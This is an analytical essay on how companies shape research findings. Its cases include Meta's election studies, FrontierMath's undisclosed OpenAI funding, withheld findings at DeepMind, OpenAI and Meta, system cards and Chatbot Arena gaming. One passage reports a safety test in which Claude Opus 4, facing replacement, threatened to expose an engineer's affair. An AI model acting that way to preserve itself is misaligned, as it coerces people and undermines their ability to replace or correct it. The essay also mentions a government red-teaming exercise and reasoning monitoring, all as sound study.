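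A company can also fund researchers whose methods already tend to give answers it likes. Suppose 100 research groups study whether a product is harmful, and each publishes two papers a year. Fifty groups run short experiments, which find harm 20% of the time, and fifty run long observational studies, which find it 60% of the time. Of the 200 papers, 80 (40%) report harm. The company then gives the first fifty groups enough money to triple their output. They now publish 300 papers a year, 60 of which report harm, while the other groups still publish 100, 60 of which report harm. The share of papers reporting harm has fallen to 30%, although no group has changed its methods or conclusions.

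Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from medicine of what they call industrial selection. Companies funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective, and those scientists often became prominent in the field. An academic may therefore be right that company money never changed any individual finding, even though it changed what the field as a whole seems to have found.

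Companies have a third kind of influence through their control of data. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for the data. They had written several papers before it emerged that the dataset was missing nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues saw no sign that Facebook had done this deliberately, but the academics had no other source to check the data against. In a newer project, Meta is giving four research teams data on teenagers' use of its platform, but the teams cannot ask which posts the teenagers saw. If particular kinds of post cause harm, as some of Meta's unpublished research suggested, the teams will have trouble detecting it.

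Researchers can design a study in a way that favours one answer. When Twitter tested whether notes written by users could slow the spread of misinformation, it measured the change in engagement with a post after a note appeared. Engagement fell, but most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared. A measure of all sharing, before and after the note, would have made the notes look much less effective.

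### One result under several thresholds

The threshold for statistical significance is another such choice. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta judged possible harms more strictly than benefits, citing the 2.6% fall in Trump votes among people who left Facebook. That result comes from *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), for which Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27% of participants $150 each to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 each to stay off for one week.

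Allcott and colleagues tested many other outcomes, including knowledge, polarisation and turnout, so they had to allow for results that look significant by chance. Ten independent tests of effects that don't exist produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 40% of the time. A simple correction is to rank the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiply each by the number of tests and divide it by its rank. If the vote result's p-value of 0.015 were the smallest of five, its corrected value, called q, would be 0.015 × 5 / 1 = 0.075. Allcott and colleagues used a more elaborate version and got 0.076, above their threshold of 0.05.

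| Rule | Who used it | Is the vote result significant? |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.1 | Meta, in an internal study of well-being | Yes (0.015) |
| p below 0.05 | Meta, in studies of voter turnout | Yes (0.015) |
| q below 0.05 | Allcott and colleagues | No (0.076) |
| q below 0.1 | Neither | Yes (0.076) |

Allcott and colleagues committed to this correction before they had the data. The lead academics, not Meta, had the final say on the plan, and the correction applied to good and bad effects alike. The example therefore doesn't show that Meta chose a strict test to hide a harm.

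The remaining complaint is that the published record as a whole is uneven. A reader who adds up the significant results from Meta's research will count benefits that passed a lenient test but miss a possible political effect because it failed a stricter one. Judging both by the same test would fix this.

Allcott and colleagues wrote only that leaving Facebook "may have reduced" votes for Trump. In *The Incoherence of Science Reform*, the political scientist Kevin Munger finds this result discouraging because the estimated effect was large enough to matter in a close election, yet the largest experiment of its kind could not distinguish it from zero.

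### How common the ties are

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, made an influential early count of company funding in AI ethics. They searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 49 who had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness since 2015, 33 gave enough information about their funding. Nineteen of these (58%) had received a grant or award from a large technology company. The number with a financial tie rises to 32 when graduate funding, internships and past jobs are included.

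Because funding is unknown for 16 professors, the share with direct company funding could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. The figures also don't show that companies singled out ethics researchers, because the share among all AI professors with known funding was also 58%. The 32 of 33 figure is less alarming than it sounds, because an internship years earlier counted as a tie just as a current grant did. Still, a university that wanted an AI ethicist with no history of industry money would have had few candidates in these departments.

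Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, used a narrower measure on a much larger sample. Of the 58,687 language technology papers they examined, 27.65% had at least one author who listed a company affiliation. The share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36% in 2022. About nine in ten of the papers with a company author also had an author from outside industry.

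Bosten and Kleinberg count every paper with a company author as having a conflict of interest, though they stress that a person can have a conflict without acting on it. Readers can see an author's printed affiliation, but not a grant, a consulting job or a former employer unless the author discloses it. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, did not require this disclosure. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a short disclosure statement or a checkbox to the submission form.

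*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined undisclosed industry ties in 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. The study looked for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or collaborated with their staff within the three to five years covered by the journals' disclosure rules. Only 8% of the papers had a company employee as an author, but 49% had a tie that the authors should have disclosed. Readers could find a tie in the paper itself in only 20% of cases. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had one of these ties.

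Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had industry ties, and the top 10% accounted for 79% of all the years of company support. Academics with ties edited 35% of the papers that had an academic editor. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer, but they assume that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named, so this figure is less certain than the others.

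The definition of a tie is broad. If an academic wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher and then studied Twitter, the second paper would count. But the search missed a lot of funding. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which the editors received company funding. Outsiders can't easily check the classifications, because the researchers withheld their dataset to protect the people in it. The researchers disclosed their own ties, including a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 that listed West as senior personnel, though he received none of the money.

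These three studies provide much better evidence of how common company ties are than of what effects they have. In medicine and nutrition, researchers have compared the conclusions of company-funded studies with those of other studies. The closest equivalent here is a comparison of topics. Papers on how people share misinformation had more company ties than average, and papers on how platforms work had fewer. This fits the theory of industrial distraction, but there was no clear difference for three other topics, and the companies may have funded people who were already interested in misinformation.

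### Meta's election studies and "independence by permission"

Meta's 2020 election project had unusually strong protections against company influence. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side. They selected 15 more researchers, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). The academics took no money from Meta, registered their research plans in advance and controlled the text of the papers. Under the agreement, Meta could not block publication of any result.

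The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He spent more than 500 hours in meetings and conducted 41 interviews. When *Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023, Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout." Wagner called the arrangement "independence by permission." He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not think other companies and universities should copy the model.

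In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) asked Wagner how well the project met his conditions for truly independent research.

| Wagner's condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| The company does not provide all the funding | Meta paid for the study, though not for the academics' time |
| Researchers have the raw data | They could check code and watch Meta's staff run analyses, but did not hold the data |
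| Researchers can learn from insiders how the platform works | They learned a great deal, but perhaps only what they knew to ask about |
| Researchers guide the order of the work | Both sides agreed on the order, with Meta guiding the choice |

Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. In one incident that fits that description, Meta refused a team's request for data on who follows whom. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used a different kind of network data, which another team in the project was working with. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had withheld information or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

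He was also unsure about the order of the papers. Meta's researchers recommended starting with the experiments that changed people's feeds, which they expected to show the smallest effects. The first headlines then suggested that Facebook was not to blame for political polarisation. But these experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the most likely to interest a leading journal, so academics working without Meta might have made the same choice.

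Meta restricted the academics' research questions more than their findings. It could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let them design new versions of the feed to test whether these would reduce polarisation. They could test whether switching off an existing feature helped, but not whether Meta could have built a better one. The second question may matter more to a regulator deciding what to require of Meta.

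The academics did not control how Meta described their results. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, presented the papers as further evidence that the platforms' main features do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Wagner and *Science* both thought some of Clegg's claims went beyond the papers. Wagner also pointed out that no serious researcher had called social media the sole cause of such polarisation. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, and held it back only after Stroud and Tucker objected strongly.

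### The feed changed during the experiment

One of the 2023 papers compared people who saw Facebook's usual feed, ordered by an algorithm, with people who saw the newest posts first. It reported that the algorithm reduced the amount of untrustworthy news people saw. A team led by Chhandak Bagchi at the University of Massachusetts Amherst later realised that Meta had changed the algorithm during the experiment. India Education Diary's *UMass Amherst-Led Team Challenges Claims About Facebook’s Algorithm and Election Misinformation* reports that Meta introduced 63 emergency "break glass" measures to make such news less visible, starting around the beginning of November 2020.

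Suppose untrustworthy sources normally supply 10% of the news in the algorithmic feed and 8% in a feed ordered by date. If emergency measures cut the algorithmic feed's share to 6%, an experiment run at that time will find that the algorithm reduces untrustworthy news, although it normally increases it. The randomised comparison is still valid for the weeks it covers, but it doesn't show how the algorithm usually behaves, which is what most readers wanted to know.

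Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the measures to fitting a factory with air filters only while someone is monitoring its pollution. They say the paper did not disclose the changes, so its reviewers could not take them into account. The timing is weak evidence that Meta tried to rig the result, because the company had an obvious reason to act against misinformation around an election, with or without an experiment. It is better evidence that preregistration cannot protect a study when one partner can change what is being studied.

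In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), González-Bailón and Lazer, two academics from the project, agree that companies have too much power over access to data but strongly reject another group's claim that the project let Meta control how researchers coded their variables. Wagner's account supports them, since he saw the academics make the final decisions on methods. A later paper from the project, *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), reports an experiment that removed political adverts from users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election and again found no detectable effect.

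### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

Unlike readers of the Meta papers, people who relied on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics for AI models, did not at first know who had paid for it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, introduced the test in November 2024 with hundreds of new problems written by mathematicians. It kept nearly all of them private so that models could not learn the answers from the web. The leading models of the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

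On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's math benchmark. Around the same time, Epoch AI updated its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to the late disclosure and said that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. It then emerged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

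Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that the institute had made a mistake. He said its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch AI had told some contributors, but not all, that an AI company was paying, without naming the company. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch AI later clarified that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.

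No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke its promise not to train on FrontierMath. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by trying several versions of a model and announcing the one that scores best. OpenAI, which had the highest score, had commissioned the questions and could see most of the answers, while outsiders had treated FrontierMath as an independent exam. OpenAI may have earned the score fairly, but outsiders had less reason to believe it than they had thought.

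Epoch AI's remedy was to prepare a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, and to run its own evaluations. A set of that size can reveal a greatly inflated score but not a modest advantage, because a model that can solve 25% of such problems will usually get between 7 and 18 of the 50 right, or 14% to 36%. OpenAI would still see the questions, so the check would work only if OpenAI did not pay someone to solve them.

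When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and it scored about 10%. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's December figure was false, because the released model differed from the one tested then, OpenAI may have let the earlier model compute for longer, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But Epoch AI's result gave outsiders a score for the model they could use, from a test OpenAI had not run.

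### What only collaboration can supply

A university could avoid all these problems by refusing company money and data, but it could not then answer some important questions. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from CSMaP, Tucker's research centre at New York University, notes that testing a platform's features in real use generally requires the platform's cooperation, which platforms rarely give. Wagner thought the academics could not have done their studies of the 2020 election without Meta. In AI, Bosten and Kleinberg credit joint work between companies and universities with major advances, including RoBERTa, the language model that OpenAI used to build its GPT-2 detector.

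*Studying People to Study AI* shows why AI safety and ethics researchers have similar needs. The study surveyed 93 of them and interviewed 17, mainly about research with human participants. A policy manager told the interviewers that the studies needed for AI policy did not yet exist. One academic had to abandon a $300,000 experiment on how people work with AI after losing a grant. Another said a typical paper that needs only computing costs less than $1,000. Companies already have the users and the money, and they see how people behave with their models every day.

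The interviewees did not conclude that companies should do this research alone. The policy manager thought it "very problematic" that people defer to AI companies for employing the best scientists, when those companies profit from making their models look robust. An academic wanted companies to work more like universities if their research was risky or they wanted it to be rigorous. Two interviewees cited a Facebook experiment on users' emotions as an example of what can go wrong ethically. The study suggests that non-profits could act as intermediaries between companies and academics, arranging access to data while protecting the research from commercial pressure. Epoch AI had a somewhat similar role with FrontierMath, but its contract stopped it from naming the company that paid.

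Universities may also have less credibility with AI safety researchers than their independence would suggest, but the evidence for this is thin. Only one interviewee, a student with one year's experience in the field, said the safety community is probably prejudiced against traditional academia. In the survey, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than others did and saw less advantage in studies of people than social researchers did, but that is a preference about methods and could exist inside any university. About 71% of the respondents worked in academia, so the survey was poorly suited to finding people who had lost faith in it. If the student is right, a safety researcher might trust a company's study over a university's because the company's staff know the models better, despite the university's freedom from commercial pressure.

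## Findings held back and safety reports written by the developers, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have accused their employers of blocking or discouraging research, and the report on a US government safety exercise has never been published. The public has also come to rely on safety reports that developers write about their own models, and some of these reports came out weeks after the models.

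### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two people said researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing the work on transformers today. Google published that work, the design behind most current language models, in 2017.

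An embargo on valuable techniques is ordinary commercial secrecy. It slows other researchers but doesn't make Google's published claims less reliable. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* summarises the more damaging allegation, that DeepMind blocked comparisons unfavourable to Gemini, Google's family of AI models. If it did, outsiders should discount a published comparison that Gemini wins, just as they should discount a passed test when the developer ran five in private and published only that one.

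DeepMind also reportedly blocked some papers on the weaknesses of other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile. Blocking these papers would deprive those systems' users of a warning, although it would not make Google look better. The Financial Times quoted a person close to DeepMind who said that it did not block papers on security flaws, and routinely published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws.

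DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed and said it remained committed to publishing research. The later articles all rely on the Financial Times interviews, so they do not independently confirm the story. The public has seen neither the rules nor a list of refused papers.

The rules may also have made it harder for DeepMind to hire and keep staff. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reports that, according to the data company Zeki, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules. However, current and former staff also mentioned low morale, large cash offers from rivals and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the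 rules.

### OpenAI's economic research

Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to a December WIRED report summarised in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). WIRED's sources said at least one other member of his team had left. Some thought OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses, while promoting favourable findings, including one that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

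Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the company's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, who is known for managing political and corporate crises. Lehane was responsible for OpenAI's reputation and also had authority over its economists, just as Google's review had given its publicity staff a say over research. This reporting line does not show that Lehane changed or stopped a study.

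OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that people also expected it to take responsibility for outcomes because it puts AI into the world. Kwon may have meant only that OpenAI should act on the problems it finds. But if researchers must have a solution before publishing a problem, unfavorable findings will come out more slowly than favorable ones.

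The accounts of the dispute don't identify a finished study that OpenAI refused to release, so outsiders can't judge whether its objections were scientific. Cunningham's complaint is consistent with an earlier one from Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research and left in October 2024. Brundage said the company reviewed its publications from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on every topic important to him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding the team he led. However, heavy review of the kind Brundage described doesn't necessarily favour good news.

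A company that publishes bad news can still be distrusted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has often warned that AI could take over many office jobs, and the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win favorable regulation.

### The unpublished US government exercise

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to get past the safeguards of several AI systems, including Meta's Llama and a tool for making video avatars. They found 139 new ways to do so, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on another WIRED investigation.

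*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) gives the organisers' account. Humane Intelligence, an AI-testing non-profit, ran the exercise with a US government partner that the paper does not name. It chose testers from the top 30 scorers in an earlier online exercise, which had enrolled 457 people. The testers also assessed a list of AI risks written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's technical standards agency. The Decoder reports that some of the list's categories were too vague to use.

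A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the testers wrote a report that never came out. The reason is less certain, but several people told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had also been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment.

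NIST did publish a report on the earlier online exercise. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of seven applications in scenarios such as planning meals and avoiding television spoilers. These topics were much less sensitive than those in the conference exercise, which covered disinformation, leaks of private data and unhealthy emotional attachment to AI.

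Officials had a good reason to keep the 139 methods private, since someone could have used them. But that reason doesn't justify withholding the number of methods found in each category, or the complaint that NIST's categories were vague. The total of 139 means little unless readers know how serious the flaws were and whether the developers fixed them. Company representatives attended the exercise, so the developers may have learned enough to fix the flaws, but their customers and other developers could not have. The US government had no product to sell here, but public bodies also have reasons to hide findings.

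### Meta's research on children

In September 2025 six current and former Meta employees told Congress and two federal agencies that the company had suppressed research on harm to children, mostly in its virtual reality products. Whistleblower Aid, which represents them, says in *Multiple company whistleblowers expose Meta for repeatedly covering up dangers to kids* (2025) that Meta deleted or doctored research showing that children, some aged 10 or younger, encountered grooming, sexual harassment and violence. AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports that the six also alleged that lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive studies after Congress began asking questions in 2021.

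Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified at a Senate hearing on 9 September. According to PBS's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee*, Sattizahn said that in an interview he conducted in Germany, a teenage boy reported sexual propositions from strangers on Meta's headsets. Sattizahn said his supervisor ordered the recording deleted.

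Other alleged restrictions applied before researchers collected any data. A letter released by Senator Blackburn's office, citing the whistleblowers' documents, says that Meta told researchers not to ask teenagers questions that might lead them to mention dieting or body image. A study designed this way can accurately report that no teenager raised these subjects, even if some were concerned about them.

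Meta replied that the whistleblowers had combined a few examples to fit a false story. MediaPost's *Meta Reportedly Buried Research On VR Risks To Children* reports that Meta pointed to 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, from the division that makes its headsets. Meta also said it had no blanket ban on research about children under 13, according to *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (Savage, 2025). Savage rejected this reply, and Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, called Meta's responses "dishonest, at best."

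Even if Meta's figures are right, they don't disprove the allegation that lawyers stopped particular studies. A company can allow 180 studies and still veto the most damaging ones. Similarly, Google's 200 papers on responsible AI didn't show how many others it had refused. The whistleblowers' evidence is also selective, since they chose which documents to disclose. But it includes internal documents and testimony from named witnesses, so it is stronger than the mostly anonymous accounts from DeepMind and OpenAI.

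### What former employees could say

Outsiders learned of these disputes largely from staff who talked about them, but in May 2024 Vox reported that employees leaving OpenAI had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said his shares were worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained similar terms. OpenAI released most former staff from the promise and removed it from its exit papers.

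While the terms applied, outsiders could learn little from former employees' silence, because someone who left without complaint may have had no concerns or may have wanted to keep their shares. The terms also made the few public critics more credible, because they had risked a lot of money to speak.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support open criticism. They also asked for protection for employees who went public after other routes had failed. Whistleblower laws mostly covered illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

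California adopted some of these ideas in SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models, if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. In the European Union, whistleblower rules were due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

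The California protection is narrow. It covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected when they report violations of the law itself or dangers from catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law probably would not protect an economist who thinks the company is hiding research on job losses, or a safety researcher who went to a newspaper.

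### What a system card contains and who checks it

For most new models, the main public evidence of safety is the developer's system card, sometimes called a model card. It usually summarises what the model can do, how often it refuses harmful requests, and how it performed in tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or breaking into computers. It also describes the safeguards and explains why the developer considered the model safe enough to release under the developer's own policy.

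The developer chooses the tests and runs most of them. Outside testers sometimes contribute, but the developer usually decides whom to invite and how much of their work to include. A safety report can therefore be accurate and still leave out what a reader most needs to know, such as how many versions of a test the developer tried or how long the testers had. Sources told Fortune that OpenAI staff got nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in 2024.

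Developers sometimes report alarming results. In May 2025 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test, set in an invented company, in which the model faced replacement and threatened to expose an engineer's affair. In one version of the scenario, it made the threat in 84% of runs. Much of the press coverage treated this as a problem specific to Anthropic's model, although the company's later tests found similar behaviour in models from several other developers. Including an unflattering result makes a system card more believable, but the headlines also gave other companies a reason to publish less.

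### Late reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Google (2025) said in February that it regularly published model cards and technical reports. On 25 March it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, records that on 3 April the head of product for Gemini said the company had not published a card because the release was "experimental." It also records that Google told Fortune it had tested the model before release.

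Google published the card on 16 April, about three weeks after the model's release, without mentioning outside testing. It added a reference to external testers on 28 April. An AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome", according to a Fortune headline.

People were already using the model when Google published the model card, though the delay doesn't show that Google skipped its tests. Calling a widely available model experimental doesn't change its risks. Outsiders also could not tell what Google had known when it decided to release the model, or whether any test result would have stopped the release.

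Elon Musk's company xAI waited longer, releasing Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no safety report and publishing a model card six weeks later, on 20 August. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. Both worked for competitors, but anyone could verify that the report was missing. OpenAI itself had released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

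These companies could set their own deadlines because publishing a card was voluntary in the United States. SB 53 now requires developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and say how far they involved outside evaluators. Developers still write the reports themselves and are allowed to remove trade secrets and details that would endanger the public.

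### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure how much developers disclose. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving one point for each disclosure that meets a stated standard. The indicators cover what goes into building a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it after release. Companies can contest their scores.

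| Edition | Developers scored | Average out of 100 | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode, 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

Scores rose in 2024 partly because the researchers asked developers to submit reports, and many disclosed new information in response. The average then fell by 18 points, partly because the 2025 edition revised the indicators and added companies that had never taken part, including xAI. Changes in the scores of companies that appear in both editions are better evidence of declining openness. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, although the revised indicators affect this comparison too.

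The index gives points for disclosure, whether or not a model is safe. A developer that openly describes poor safety testing can score better than one that tests thoroughly in secret. The researchers generally can't check whether a company's statements are true. A high score therefore means outsiders have more to examine.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare measurement of selective reporting in AI. It examines Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, and companies advertise a high rank.

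The site let some companies test several versions of a model privately, then publish the rating of only one. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

This can raise a rating even if no version is better than another. Suppose Meta's 27 versions were equally good, and random variation in the votes typically moved a rating by about 10 points (a standard deviation of 10). The highest rating would then be, on average, about 20 points above the versions' true level. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect by submitting two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052.

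They also found that a few companies received much more of the site's data than others. They estimated that Google received 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they trained a model on a large share of Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. That test used an AI judge instead of human voters, so the gain on the site itself might differ.

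LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the paper contained factual errors. It said that any developer could test privately, that it had explained this policy publicly in 2024, and that choosing the version people prefer is a normal part of building a product. It estimated that picking the best of 50 versions would add only about 11 points, and said that new votes after release would gradually remove the advantage.

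LMArena has a good point if the versions really differ in quality, because the winner may then deserve its rating. But this defence works only if the company releases the winning version. Meta had advertised the rating of a chattier, experimental Llama 4 model different from the one people could download, which ranked far lower. LMArena said that Meta had not met its expectations for developers, and it changed its policies.

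Several of Singh's co-authors worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard, but outsiders can check much of their analysis against public data. The leaderboard measures which answers people like, so the study provides little direct evidence about safety. It does show that companies use private attempts when they are given them. A developer has even more freedom with safety tests that it runs on its own computers, where nobody else can count the attempts.

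### What company research leaves out

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for gaps in a much larger body of work. They identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 generative AI papers that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Of the 1,178, companies produced 383 and universities 795. (Their table lists only 8,261 generative AI papers, and reaches 9,439 if the safety papers are counted on top. The safety share was therefore either 12% or 14%.)

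Company research concentrated on problems that developers can study before release, such as training a model to follow instructions and testing its abilities. Research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for eight subjects that matter once people use a model, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They divided credit for joint papers among the institutions involved.

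| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 |
| Influence on behaviour, including persuasion | 16 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |

About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered any of the eight subjects. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on the risk that people become addicted to AI systems or form relationships with them, although families were already suing the chatbot company Character.ai over harm to teenagers. Only four papers were about the filters that companies place around their models.

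The keyword search probably missed some relevant work. For example, it would not count a paper on emotional dependence under behaviour unless the title or abstract also contained a word such as "addictive" or "persuasive." Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, where companies report some of their persuasion tests, and did not collect papers from Meta's website. Their data lacked an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. These gaps make the exact percentages less reliable than the broad pattern.

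Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and the influence of people who worry mainly about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, but they tested neither explanation. Commercial incentives can't be the whole cause, because only 6% of papers from universities, which don't sell chatbots, dealt with the neglected subjects. Lack of data may matter more at universities. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers protected access to records of how people use their models. This recommendation fits the aims of the AI Disclosures Project, which produced the paper and promotes corporate disclosure.

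A count of published papers also can't show whether a company never studied a subject or studied it and withheld the results. For example, Strauss and colleagues found that the number of public papers from DeepMind fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, which could reflect stricter review or the transfer of researchers to Gemini. Gaps in company research affect the whole field because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities.

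### Reasons for secrecy and the charge of safety hoarding

Companies have four main reasons to withhold research. Publication might reveal trade secrets, help people misuse a model, or give someone evidence for a lawsuit. It also takes time, and researchers may prefer starting a new project to writing up a minor result.

Critics suspect a fifth motive, which some call safety hoarding. A laboratory that does this keeps a useful safety method private to gain an advantage, perhaps to sell the safest model or look better than its rivals to regulators. Other companies then build powerful models without the method or spend months rediscovering it, and outsiders can't check whether it works. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes a similar problem in AI research generally, where private work slows the exchange of ideas.

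The companies have published some safety methods. Anthropic described how it trains models to follow a written set of principles, and in 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind jointly recommended monitoring the reasoning models write out before answering. Some safety methods also make models more useful, so publishing them could speed up the development that worries safety researchers. For example, OpenAI helped develop a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers to make them follow human wishes, and this method later helped make ChatGPT a successful product.

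There is little public evidence of hoarding in this strict sense. The complaints at OpenAI and Meta were about findings of harm, which a company may want to hide for other reasons. DeepMind's embargo could cover safety methods, but the reports on it do not name any. Published methods don't show whether a company withheld others.

Each motive should leave a different pattern in what a company withholds.

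| Motive | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | The company removes dangerous details but gives them privately to people who can fix the problem | It also withholds harmless parts, such as totals |
| Trade secrets | It delays papers on techniques but publishes test scores, good or bad | It blocks unfavourable comparisons that reveal no technique |
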